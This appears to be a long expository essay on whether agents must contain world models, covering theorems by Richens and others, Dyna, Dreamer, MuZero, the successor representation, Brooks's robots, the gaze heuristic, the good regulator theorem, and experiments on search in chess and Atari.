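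Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. If every goal is about the next state, an optimal agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, and knowing this puts no limit on any single probability. An agent whose goal is to be in room A in one step can know that walking on through L is its best option without knowing whether it works 80% of the time or 8%. Probabilities start to matter when the agent has to compare one chain of events with another.

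### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers then used a simpler set of either-or goals to estimate every transition probability from the agents' choices.

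| Training steps | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Making the goals deeper stops improving the estimates fairly soon, presumably because the remaining error comes from the agent. An agent that has seen 500 steps has a crude idea of the environment, and more questions can't extract a better one. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good as long as the average failure rate was low.

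The agents in this test were model-based, meaning that each built a forward model from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its behaviour if the agent has one. Here, only the proof supports the further claim that an agent without a built-in model acquires one.

### Random policies and hidden states

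The original proof covers deterministic agents that see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. Random choices can obscure some of what an agent knows. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every either-or goal would still do at least half as well as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing. The new proof therefore requires δ to be below ½, and its bound is looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 with 25 attempts, compared with 0.105 for deterministic agents. With 250 attempts, it falls to about 0.046.

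He also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Instead of counting successes, the outsider can offer the agent a choice between reaching A r times in a row and missing it once. If the true probability is 0.8, seven in a row has a chance of 0.21 and a single miss has a chance of 0.20, so an optimal agent chooses the streak. At eight in a row, the chance falls to 0.17 and the agent chooses the miss. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the probability is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

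The result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This looks paradoxical, because an agent that can't see where it is must still know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that his goals refer to the true states and set no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts, and may reach a goal without noticing. It needs skill only for its first move, when it must judge which half of the bet is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He suspects that a penalty for slowness might also make the result fail.

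This explanation also makes the original theorem less surprising. A bet on whether A will come up more than eight times in ten is almost a direct question about a probability, so an agent that wins such bets has to know the answer. The substantive assumption is that a generally capable agent would do well at them. The theorem implies nothing about an agent that pursues one fixed goal, such as winning at chess.

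### Knowledge in pieces

No real agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that looks only at the present state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They conclude that it is a mistake to ask for a guarantee over all goals. An agent that buys things online, for example, may depend heavily on knowing what happens when it logs in or submits the order form, yet be completely wrong about pages it never uses.

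They replace the overall guarantee with one for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that depend on one transition alone, its choices give an estimate of that transition's probability. One part of the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the other depends on δ. A practical weakness of the test is that the tester must already know the true probability to certify the agent's version of it. But the result fits real agents better than the original does. Under the revised claim, competence at a task requires knowledge of the transitions that the task depends on, and is little evidence of knowledge of the rest.

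An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in also needs memory. Suppose two mazes have identical junctions, but the food is on the left in one and on the right in the other. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that does nearly optimally in both mazes must reach the junction with different memory contents in each. A single bit that distinguishes the mazes would be enough. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the memory also predicts the value of every action for a rich set of one-step test goals. That is a strong assumption, because each of those values is itself an average over the possible next states.

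In a related theorem, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model, which represents what causes what. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains intuitively that to keep control of an outcome while things around it change, an agent has to know what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

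An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its world than to reach many goals in a stable one. Suppose a lever switches on a lamp and a hum at the same moment. While nothing changes, an agent with goals about the lamp and the hum only has to know how likely the lever is to produce each combination of the two. If someone then silences the hum, whether the lamp also goes dark depends on whether the hum drives the lamp, and the transition probabilities from before the change are compatible with either answer.

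### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say their result proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The conference version of their paper was titled *General agents need world models*. The later "contain" is closer to what they proved, because "need" suggests that the agent does something with the model. Their conference poster includes the line "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which implies that an agent trained without a built-in forward model can become general, but will have learned the dynamics if it does.

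A look-up table would satisfy the theorem, because the proof counts any mapping from goals and histories to actions as an agent. For the ten-walk bets about corridor L, the table needs only eleven entries for the first turn: "right" for every k from 0 to 7, and "left" for 8, 9 and 10. By querying the table, the outsider would find the switch at 8 and recover a probability of about 0.8. Somebody else could build a forward model from the information in the table, but the table itself makes no predictions and runs no simulation.

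Such a table can't grow to cover a general agent. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth n with just two options grows roughly as 2 to the power (2n × states × actions). In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this gives about 2⁶⁰⁰ goals at depth 3, and the table would also need separate entries for different histories. The essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* likewise argues that an infinite table of precomputed responses is conceivable, but no model has the memory to store it. It predicts that shallow pattern-matching will fail where an agent can't fill the gaps between a small stock of learned responses.

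As in the example of the building with locked doors, the size argument rules out a table but not a trained policy that computes its answers from a more compact form. Richens and colleagues add that in a neural network the model must be encoded in the internal activity, since the activity determines the choice. That is true of the network's activity across all the goals it might receive. But on any single run it has one goal, and its activity need only contain what determines that one choice. A researcher who looks inside during that run may therefore find no forward model, even though the theorem holds.

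### Simulating in advance

Dyna, the architecture that Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, moves the simulation to an earlier time. The agent keeps stored values and a forward model side by side, and runs through a short cycle:

1. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, and corrects the stored value of the action it took.
2. It records what happened in its forward model.
3. It picks some states and actions from its past, gets the predicted outcome of each from the model, and corrects the stored values as if these things had really happened.

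Real and imagined experience go through the same rule,

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

and when the agent has to choose, it simply takes the action with the highest stored value. When the food in room A dropped from 10 units to 5, the agent with stored values and no model needed 17 real trips before it stopped turning left. A Dyna agent can make those 17 trips in its model before it next comes to S.

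Imagined steps can reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In a small maze example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent with no imagined steps needed about 25 runs to learn a near-optimal route. With five imagined steps after each real one, it needed about five runs, and with fifty, about three.

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, does the same with neural networks and images. In the third version, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the internal state consists of a running memory, which the network updates from its previous state and action, and a random sample that stands for what the memory leaves uncertain. While the agent acts, the network uses the current image to draw this sample. In imagination there is no image, so the network draws the sample from its own prediction. It learns from recorded experience to reconstruct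 the images and rewards, and to predict without the image the samples it drew with the image.

The agent then trains two more networks entirely on imagined experience. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* estimates value. Each imagined run starts from a state in the recorded experience, and the actor acts inside the model for about fifteen steps. The run's score is the predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate of what comes after the last step, and training makes actions that did better than expected more likely. To act in the real environment, Dreamer encodes what it has seen and takes the action the actor proposes, without comparing possible futures.

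Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for their agent, Dreamer, on more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. This takes a long series of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. So an agent can carry out long tasks without simulating as it acts. But Dreamer learned its policy from an enormous number of simulated rollouts, so it is no evidence that agents can do without simulation altogether.

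### Storing the results of a search

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, amortises its search. The visit counts at the end of a search are usually a better guide than the prior it started from, and training adjusts the network to produce the better guide directly:

$$\text{loss}=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Here *z* is the final result of the game, *v* the network's estimate of it, π the share of visits that the search gave to each move and *p* the prior. (The full loss also has a small penalty on large weights.)

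Suppose the prior gives move X a probability of 0.7 and move Y 0.3, and after 800 simulations the search has visited X 200 times and Y 600 times. Training pushes the prior for this position towards 0.25 for X and 0.75 for Y. When a similar position comes up, the network gives Y the higher probability before any search. The search then starts from a better prior and can improve on it further, and the result becomes the next training target.

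AlphaZero still searches when it plays, and it uses amortisation to improve that search. Researchers have tested how strong such a network is in chess with the search turned off. Amortisation certainly reduces flexibility. If someone changed the rules so that knights could no longer jump over other pieces, a program that searches could apply the new rule in its tree immediately, though its prior and values would still reflect the old one. The network alone would keep selecting jumps until it had trained on new games.

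### Storing expected visits

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), stores something between a value and a forward model. For each state it holds the number of times the agent can expect to visit every other state later on, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}(S_{t+k}=s')\;\middle|\;S_t=s\right]$$

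The bold 1 stands for one if the agent is in s′ at that step and zero otherwise. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each expected count by the reward in that state and adds up:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

In the maze, the agent keeps one row of counts for turning left at S and one for turning right. The row for left has 0.8 for room A and 0.2 for room B, and the row for right has 1 for room C. With 10 units of food in A, the agent's row for left gives left a value of 8, as before. When the agent finds out that A holds only 5, the same row gives 4, and the agent turns right on its next visit. The agent needs only a few multiplications to make this choice, with no rollout.

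The agent doesn't need a forward model to learn these rows. After each real step from s to s′ it corrects the row for s with

$$M(s,\cdot)\leftarrow M(s,\cdot)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',\cdot)-M(s,\cdot)\right]$$

where 1ₛ adds one visit for the state it is in now. This is the same sort of correction that a model-free agent makes to its values, applied to a whole row of counts. Unlike Dyna, Dreamer and AlphaZero, such an agent may never have simulated anything, so it is the best example of knowledge that guides action in another form.

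The counts are weak because they depend on the agent's habits. Suppose A again holds 10 units of food, and corridor R has a side door to a storeroom. The agent has always walked past the door because the storeroom was empty, but someone now shows it 20 units of food there. A rollout through the side door would give right a value of 20. The row for right still has one expected visit to C and none to the storeroom, so it gives right a value of 6, and the agent turns left for 8.

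### When the corridor changes

A change in the transitions causes a more basic problem. Suppose the storeroom is removed again, and an experimenter rearranges the far end of corridor L so that it leads to A with probability only 0.3. She carries the agent to L, lets it walk on from there until it has learned the new odds, and then puts it back at S.

An agent with a forward model has changed one entry, from 0.8 to 0.3. Its rollout from S uses the new entry and gives left a value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent turns right for 6. The agent with the successor representation has corrected the row for L, because that is where it was walking, but its row for left at S still has 0.8 for room A. It therefore values left at 8 instead of 3 and turns left, even though it has already learned what happens in L.

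Defenders of stored knowledge reply that replay can correct the table. While the agent rests, it can replay remembered steps such as "S, left, L" and apply the correction rule each time. With α at 0.1, each replay moves the row for left a tenth of the way towards the row for L. After five replays, the entry for A has dropped to just under 0.6, which puts left at 5.95 and makes right the better choice. After fifty replays, left is worth about 3.03. Russek and colleagues built a Dyna agent that uses replay in this way to correct its expected visits as well as its values. With enough replay, it handles the changed corridor and the storeroom too.

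They also considered an agent that keeps the one-step transition probabilities and recomputes the expected visits from them whenever it needs to. If T is the table of one-step probabilities under the agent's policy, the calculation is

$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\gamma^3T^3+\dots$$

Each further term applies T once more and so predicts one step further ahead. The agent chains its forward model just as a rollout does, but for all paths at once instead of by sampling individual imagined paths. This hardly counts as avoiding simulation.

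Replay is a better defence, but it takes time. An agent that learns about the corridor in the evening and chooses the next morning can have a correct table by then. If it has to choose a few seconds after the change, it will go left unless it can simulate the consequences on the spot. Psychologists have used this difference to design experiments on people.

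## The view that skilled action can do without an internal model

Rollouts, replay and tables of expected visits all use information the agent carries about how its world changes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that most behaviour doesn't need such information. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he wrote that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligence, and that it is "better to use the world as its own model".

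His reasons were practical. A robot's map goes out of date when someone moves a chair, and the robot then has to notice the change and repair the map. If it looks again instead, it gets the chair's current position without having a map to repair. Frequent sensing also avoids the errors that compound over long rollouts.

### Brooks's layered robots

Most robots of the time worked in a fixed order: they sensed, updated a model, made a plan and carried it out. Brooks divided the work by activity instead. Each layer of his robots connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour by itself. He built the lowest layer, tested it in ordinary rooms, and only then added the next. An early robot with a ring of sonar sensors had three layers:

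1. *Avoid.* Every second, the sonars measure the distance to objects all around. One module stops the robot if something is dead ahead. Another treats each object as if it were pushing the robot away, four times as hard at one metre as at two. It adds up the pushes, and if the total is large enough, the robot turns and drives in that direction.
2. *Wander.* Every ten seconds or so, a module picks a random heading. It treats this heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from the objects, and sends the result to the motors in place of the lower layer's command.
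3. *Explore.* This layer picks a distant place and steers towards it, overriding the random headings. The robot still swerves round obstacles on the way, so the layer measures how far it has strayed and corrects its course.

If a person steps in front of this robot, it swerves. No part of it has identified a person or predicted a collision.

A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices in much the same way. One behaviour drove it up to things that looked like cans, the arm reached out when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. The parts exchanged hardly any messages and coordinated by sensing the effects of each other's actions. If someone took the can away, the hand stayed open because nothing broke the beam, and Herbert had no plan to revise.

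These robots have no forward model, but they may have a state representation, since their sonar readings encode what is near the robot now. Brooks later complained that critics had misread him on this point. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his clarification that a robot may contain "representations which are partial models of the world". Brooks rejected the complete, objective model that lists every object and tracks it over time.

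The philosopher David Kirsh describes the approach as exchanging representation for control. Kirsh (1991) points out in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that the robot can appear to choose between goals without predicting anything, but only because its designer has wired in which behaviour overrides which. The designer needs to know a good deal about the robot's surroundings, such as which simple feature reliably marks a door.

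### Catching a fly ball

A fielder in baseball or cricket can catch a ball without ever working out where it will land. He seems to need a forward model to predict this, because he has to get to the right place in the few seconds the ball is in the air.

The simplest method is for a ball that is already high. The fielder watches it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls this the *gaze heuristic*. If *h* is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes, *x* its horizontal distance from him and α the angle of his gaze above the horizontal, then

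$$\tan\alpha=\frac{h}{x}\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{h}{\tan\alpha}$$

With α fixed, *x* shrinks in proportion to *h*. When the ball has come down to eye level, it has also reached the fielder.

Early in the flight the ball is still climbing, so the angle has to grow. Seville Chapman, in *Catching a Baseball* (1968), worked out how. Ignoring air resistance, suppose the ball travels horizontally at speed *u* and lands after *T* seconds. At time *t* its height is ½g*t*(*T* − *t*), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from a fielder at the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). Dividing one by the other gives

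$$\tan\alpha=\frac{g\,t}{2u}$$

so for a fielder in the right place, the tangent rises at a constant rate. Take a ball that leaves the bat at 20 metres per second upwards and 15 forwards. With g rounded to 10, it lands after four seconds, 60 metres away. Three fielders who stand still see this:

| Time | Height of ball | Tangent seen from 50 m | From 60 m | From 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
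| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

From 50 metres the tangent rises faster and faster, so the fielder should run back. From 70 metres its rise slows down, so he should run in. If he runs in at 2.5 metres per second, he sees it rise by a steady 0.29 every second, and he meets the ball as it lands.

The method still works when air resistance, spin or wind changes the ball's flight. As long as the fielder can run fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily, *x* still has to reach zero when *h* does. Fink, Foo and Warren tested whether people do this in *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality* (2009), by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players' running matched Chapman's rule and didn't match running to a predicted landing point.

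The fielder therefore uses no forward model of the ball and little representation of its state. He needn't know its height, distance or speed, but he does need to register the angle and how it is changing.

### The Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used an even simpler example, keeping a steam engine at a constant speed while the steam pressure and workload vary. A computer could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, measuring the pressure, calculating a correction and moving the throttle valve.

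James Watt's governor does it with a spindle that the engine turns. Two hinged arms with heavy balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve and slows the engine. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder gives the equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=(n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

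Here ω is the speed of the engine, *n* the gearing, *l* the length of the arms and *r* the friction in the hinges. The three terms are the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the drag. At a steady speed the arms settle at the angle θ where cos θ = g/(*l*(*n*ω)²). With arms 40 centimetres long and a spindle that turns once a second, θ is about 52 degrees. If the engine runs 10% faster, θ is about 59 degrees.

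The governor has no forward model, since nothing in it makes predictions. Van Gelder also denied that it has a state representation. The angle matches the speed only when both are steady. The rest of the time each is continuously changing the other, and he thought this relationship too close and tangled to describe as one representing the other. He and Robert Port wanted to describe cognition in general this way, as a "structure of mutually and simultaneously influencing change" (quoted in Bechtel 1998, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*).

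William Bechtel answered that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the engine, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses it. Much of this dispute is about what "representation" means. If a representation is anything inside a system that varies with something outside and guides what the system does, the arm angle is one. Kirsh makes the same observation about Brooks's robots, which are full of wires whose signals vary with things in the room. If a representation has to be a symbol that the system can combine with others, or something the system can use when the engine isn't there, the governor has none.

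### Must a good regulator be a model?

The good regulator theorem, which Richens and colleagues criticised, seems to rule out this view. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown that successful regulation requires making a model. They concluded that a brain that regulates its owner's survival well must learn by forming models of its environment.

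In their set-up, an event *s* in the system and a response *r* from the regulator together determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is better the lower the entropy of its outcomes,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

which measures how unpredictable they are. Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and a building's control system can heat, cool or do nothing. If it heats on only half of the cold days but otherwise responds correctly, the building is comfortable five days in six and cold on the sixth, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If it heats on every cold day, the entropy is zero. (It would also be zero if the building were freezing every day, since the measure rewards constancy and not comfort.)

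The proof has two steps. First, an optimal regulator never responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes, because a regulator that did could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of those outcomes is more common overall. Second, if an optimal regulator uses several responses to one event, they all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one. This leaves a fixed response to each event, a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

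By that standard, the rule "heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot, otherwise do nothing" is a model of the weather, although it is just a policy. Conant and Ashby's theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. They say that others may do just as well without being models, though these are needlessly complicated.

John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. He objects that a regulator would count as a model even if it only copied the system's state to its output. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth repairs the theorem by letting the regulator see only some input data. He shows that the simplest optimal regulator then *behaves like* one that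 first estimates the state and then responds to the estimate, but this doesn't show that the regulator contains an estimate.

Wentworth then asks what would force the regulator to contain a model, and finds four conditions. The regulator has to decide optimally. It has to receive some information early and store it until the decision. Storage has to be scarce, so that the regulator keeps as little as possible. And later information has to determine which of many different problems it faces. A doctor who examines a patient in the morning and learns in the afternoon which drugs are available is in roughly this position. If only one drug could ever be available, she would only have to remember whether to give it, but if any of fifty might be, she needs to remember how likely each illness is. Wentworth proves that under these conditions, the stored information must match the probabilities of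 the system's possible states, given what the regulator saw.

That is a real internal model, but the proof requires the regulator to represent the state, not to run a forward model. The proof also doesn't apply to the fielder or the governor, because the information they need is available when they act and their problem is always the same. The theorem of Richens and colleagues likewise doesn't apply to agents whose goals are all immediate.

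Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model, and they take this to suggest that the 1970 result doesn't generalise easily. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer supplies the model in this account, so Brooks could accept the theorem without changing how he builds robots.

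### Tasks with nothing to react to

A better objection to Brooks is that his examples are too easy. According to Kirsh, Brooks and his colleagues claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and Kirsh grants that a surprising amount doesn't. Kirsh's example is a jigsaw puzzle. The player has to look carefully but doesn't have to think ahead, because whether a piece fits depends only on the pieces already there, and one correct placement never spoils another. If she is unsure about a piece, she can try it.

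Kirsh states two conditions for controlling action without an internal model. The agent must be able to perceive enough cues from where it is, and the actions those cues prompt must have no irreversibly bad effects later on. Much of ordinary life fails one or the other, including activities that involve predicting other agents, taking precautions against things out of sight, following advice or a recipe, solving problems such as how to make room in a refrigerator, and creating something new. Making tea requires both feedback and anticipation. Feedback can guide pouring and stirring, but somebody has to put out the right number of cups before the guests sit down and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour.

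The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, call the hard cases "representation-hungry" problems. These require reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or responding to a property with no common physical sign. The governor works because the engine is always turning its spindle. An engine that someone might build next year can't turn a spindle, so an agent that takes it into account needs something inside it to stand in for the engine. Picking out everything valuable in a room is a problem of the second kind. A stamp, a ring and a signed contract don't look alike, so no simple cue is enough to identify them all.

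This argument is strong against the claim that cognition in general works like the governor, but it gives less support to simulation, because an agent can represent an absent thing without simulating anything. A trained aversion is enough to explain why an animal that once fell ill at a water hole may avoid the place for years, although the danger is no longer perceptible. Kirsh, too, allows that a creature might be "pre-tuned to the future" instead of reasoning about it. Mental simulation is only one of the alternatives to reacting that he lists, along with remembering similar cases, taking advice and leaving oneself reminders.

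### Feedback and irreversible choices

Feedback also has to arrive in time. A large ship keeps turning after the helmsman centres the rudder, so if he waits to centre it until the ship points the right way, the ship overshoots. Conant and Ashby similarly point out that control that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because an error has to happen first. In their example, a cow's brain raises its heat production when its blood cools. But the cow's skin also senses cold air, and its body starts to produce more heat before the blood has cooled. So an animal can counter some disturbances in advance with only an early cue and a fixed response to it.

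Acting without an internal model works for disturbances that give a reliable warning and recur often enough for evolution or learning to fit a response to them. It doesn't help an agent make a one-time, irreversible choice in circumstances it hasn't met before.

The fielder faces both kinds of task within a few seconds. He can start running in the wrong direction and still make the catch, because he keeps correcting as the angle changes. Then he has to throw the ball to a teammate. He can't adjust the throw once the ball leaves his hand, so he has to get the speed and direction right beforehand. After years of practice he may do this without imagining the flight, using a policy that turns distance directly into effort. But that policy depends on what he has learned about where throws land, whereas he could make the catch without knowing where the ball would come down.

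## Whether simulating at the moment of choice improves decisions

Researchers can test whether simulation improves a trained system's choices by letting it act with its search on, then with the search off, and comparing the scores. They can't run a comparable test on a fielder choosing a throw, because they can't switch off his imagination.

Researchers testing whether simulating at the moment of choice improves decisions have to be careful about which searches they switch off. MuZero searches during training, which improves its policy, and again each time it acts. An agent that never searched might do badly only because it had learned less.

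### Search in training and search in play

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects on eight tasks. Three involved controlling simulated bodies, and the others were two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers trained versions of MuZero that used deep search for some purposes but not others. They scaled the scores so that 0% matches a randomly initialised policy and 100% matches the full MuZero.

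| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it predicts one step at most) | 46.7% |
| To choose its actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute the targets that its policy trains on | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose its actions after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. An agent that trained with search but then acted on its policy alone kept about nine tenths of the score it got when it also searched at test time. Searching at test time helped a lot in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, but did little in most other tasks.

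Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, the two tasks people would expect to need the most planning.

Extra search at test time didn't help either. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below its level at the normal budget, possibly because errors in the learned model compounded. They then removed those errors by letting the agents search with the real game instead, but larger budgets still added only about 2 points. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that the policy was already nearly optimal, so search could improve it little.

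### Chess with and without search

Chess has far more positions than any policy can be trained on, so it is a harder test for an agent without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to play chess. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, rate every legal move in each position, taking 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict the rating from the position and the move. It plays by rating every legal move and picking the one rated highest.

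The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorized answers can't explain that score.

Against other programs, however, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons, including occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit more reliably than people do. In positions where several moves looked completely winning, the network sometimes switched between different ways to win and never finished the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

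Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included the engines AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, both with and without search. Each engine has a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which rates positions.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
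| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |

Search raised the rating of the chess engine Leela to 440 Elo points above that of its better network alone, a lead that predicts a score of about 93% in games between the two. Leela's value network without search came close to AlphaZero with search, so better training can make up for the lack of search. But search still improved Leela by almost as much as it improved the weaker AlphaZero.

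The "value network only" rows also involve a little simulation. A value network rates positions, so to choose a move the program must first work out the position that each legal move would produce. This one-step prediction may account for some of the value networks' lead over the policy networks, though the two also differ in what they learned.

Ruoss and colleagues note that the Leela team has since built transformers of similar size that play better than theirs with less computation, so play without search can exceed a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also doubt that a larger network alone would close the gap to Stockfish. All these comparisons concern search that programmers built in, but a network without it may have learned to look ahead within its own layers.

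### A learned model or a good memory

If most of the benefit comes from training, an agent might not need a forward model even for training, because it could replay its memories of real steps instead. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argued that replay should usually work at least as well. Suppose an agent takes a situation it has been in, uses its model to predict what would follow, and learns from the prediction. A perfect model would only reproduce what the agent already remembers, and an imperfect one would produce something worse.

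They tested this by comparing their own agent with SimPLe, which had learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each by training its policy entirely inside a learned model. Their agent had no such model and trained on replayed memories from a similar amount of play. It did better in 17 of the 26 games, and its median score was roughly 25% higher. It used 3.2 million replayed steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

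Van Hasselt and colleagues still saw a use for forward models. Unlike a memory, which contains only what the agent did, a forward model can predict what would follow from an action the agent has never tried in its present situation. In a small grid of four rooms, their agent reached its goal in fewer steps when it searched further ahead before each move. The model's errors also do less damage when the agent uses the model only to choose actions. If the model predicts a shortcut through a wall, the agent walks into the wall and learns that the shortcut isn't there, whereas an agent that trains on the imagined shortcut corrupts its stored values.

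Later results from Hamrick and colleagues fit this suggestion. Choosing actions by search during training raised the median score from 46.7% to 66.7%, even though the agent used only one-step predictions to learn from the resulting experience.

Learning to predict can also improve a policy. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns to predict future states alongside its actions. Without the predictive part, its success rate fell from 97.40% to 96.05% on one set of tasks and from 72.70% to 65.49% on another. The comparison didn't involve trying out rival actions, so the drop is evidence of what the controller gained from learning to predict.

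### Models that are right for some policies only

Part of the reason search added so little to MuZero at test time lies in what its model learns. MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, which asks a model to get rewards and values right and nothing else. Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined the idea precisely in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They start from a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 that assign values to states. A model with rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every state *s*, every policy π in Π and every function *v* in 𝒱,

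$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big]$$

The left side is the value the model predicts one step ahead, and the right side is the true value. Each action is weighted by π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the policy takes it.

Suppose Π contains a single policy, which always turns left at S in the maze. The probability of turning right is zero, so the equation does not constrain what the model predicts for a right turn. The model could predict that turning right leads straight into room A, with its 10 units of food, and still be value equivalent for this policy. A planner that used the model to compare both turns would choose right for 10 units over left for 8, and end up in room C with 6.

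Requiring a model to satisfy the equation for more policies leaves fewer ways for it to be wrong. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) explains that if Π and 𝒱 contain every possible policy and function, only the true model of the environment qualifies. Designers accept smaller sets because the resulting models can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity, according to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). But planning searches for a policy better than the current one, and that policy may lie outside Π.

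He and colleagues looked for this problem in MuZero agents they had trained to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play Breakout. The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over short horizons and got worse over longer ones. They also saved each agent at several points in training and used its early model to evaluate its later, better policy. The errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. If a model underestimates the value of a good policy, the agent can't discover that policy by searching more with the same model.

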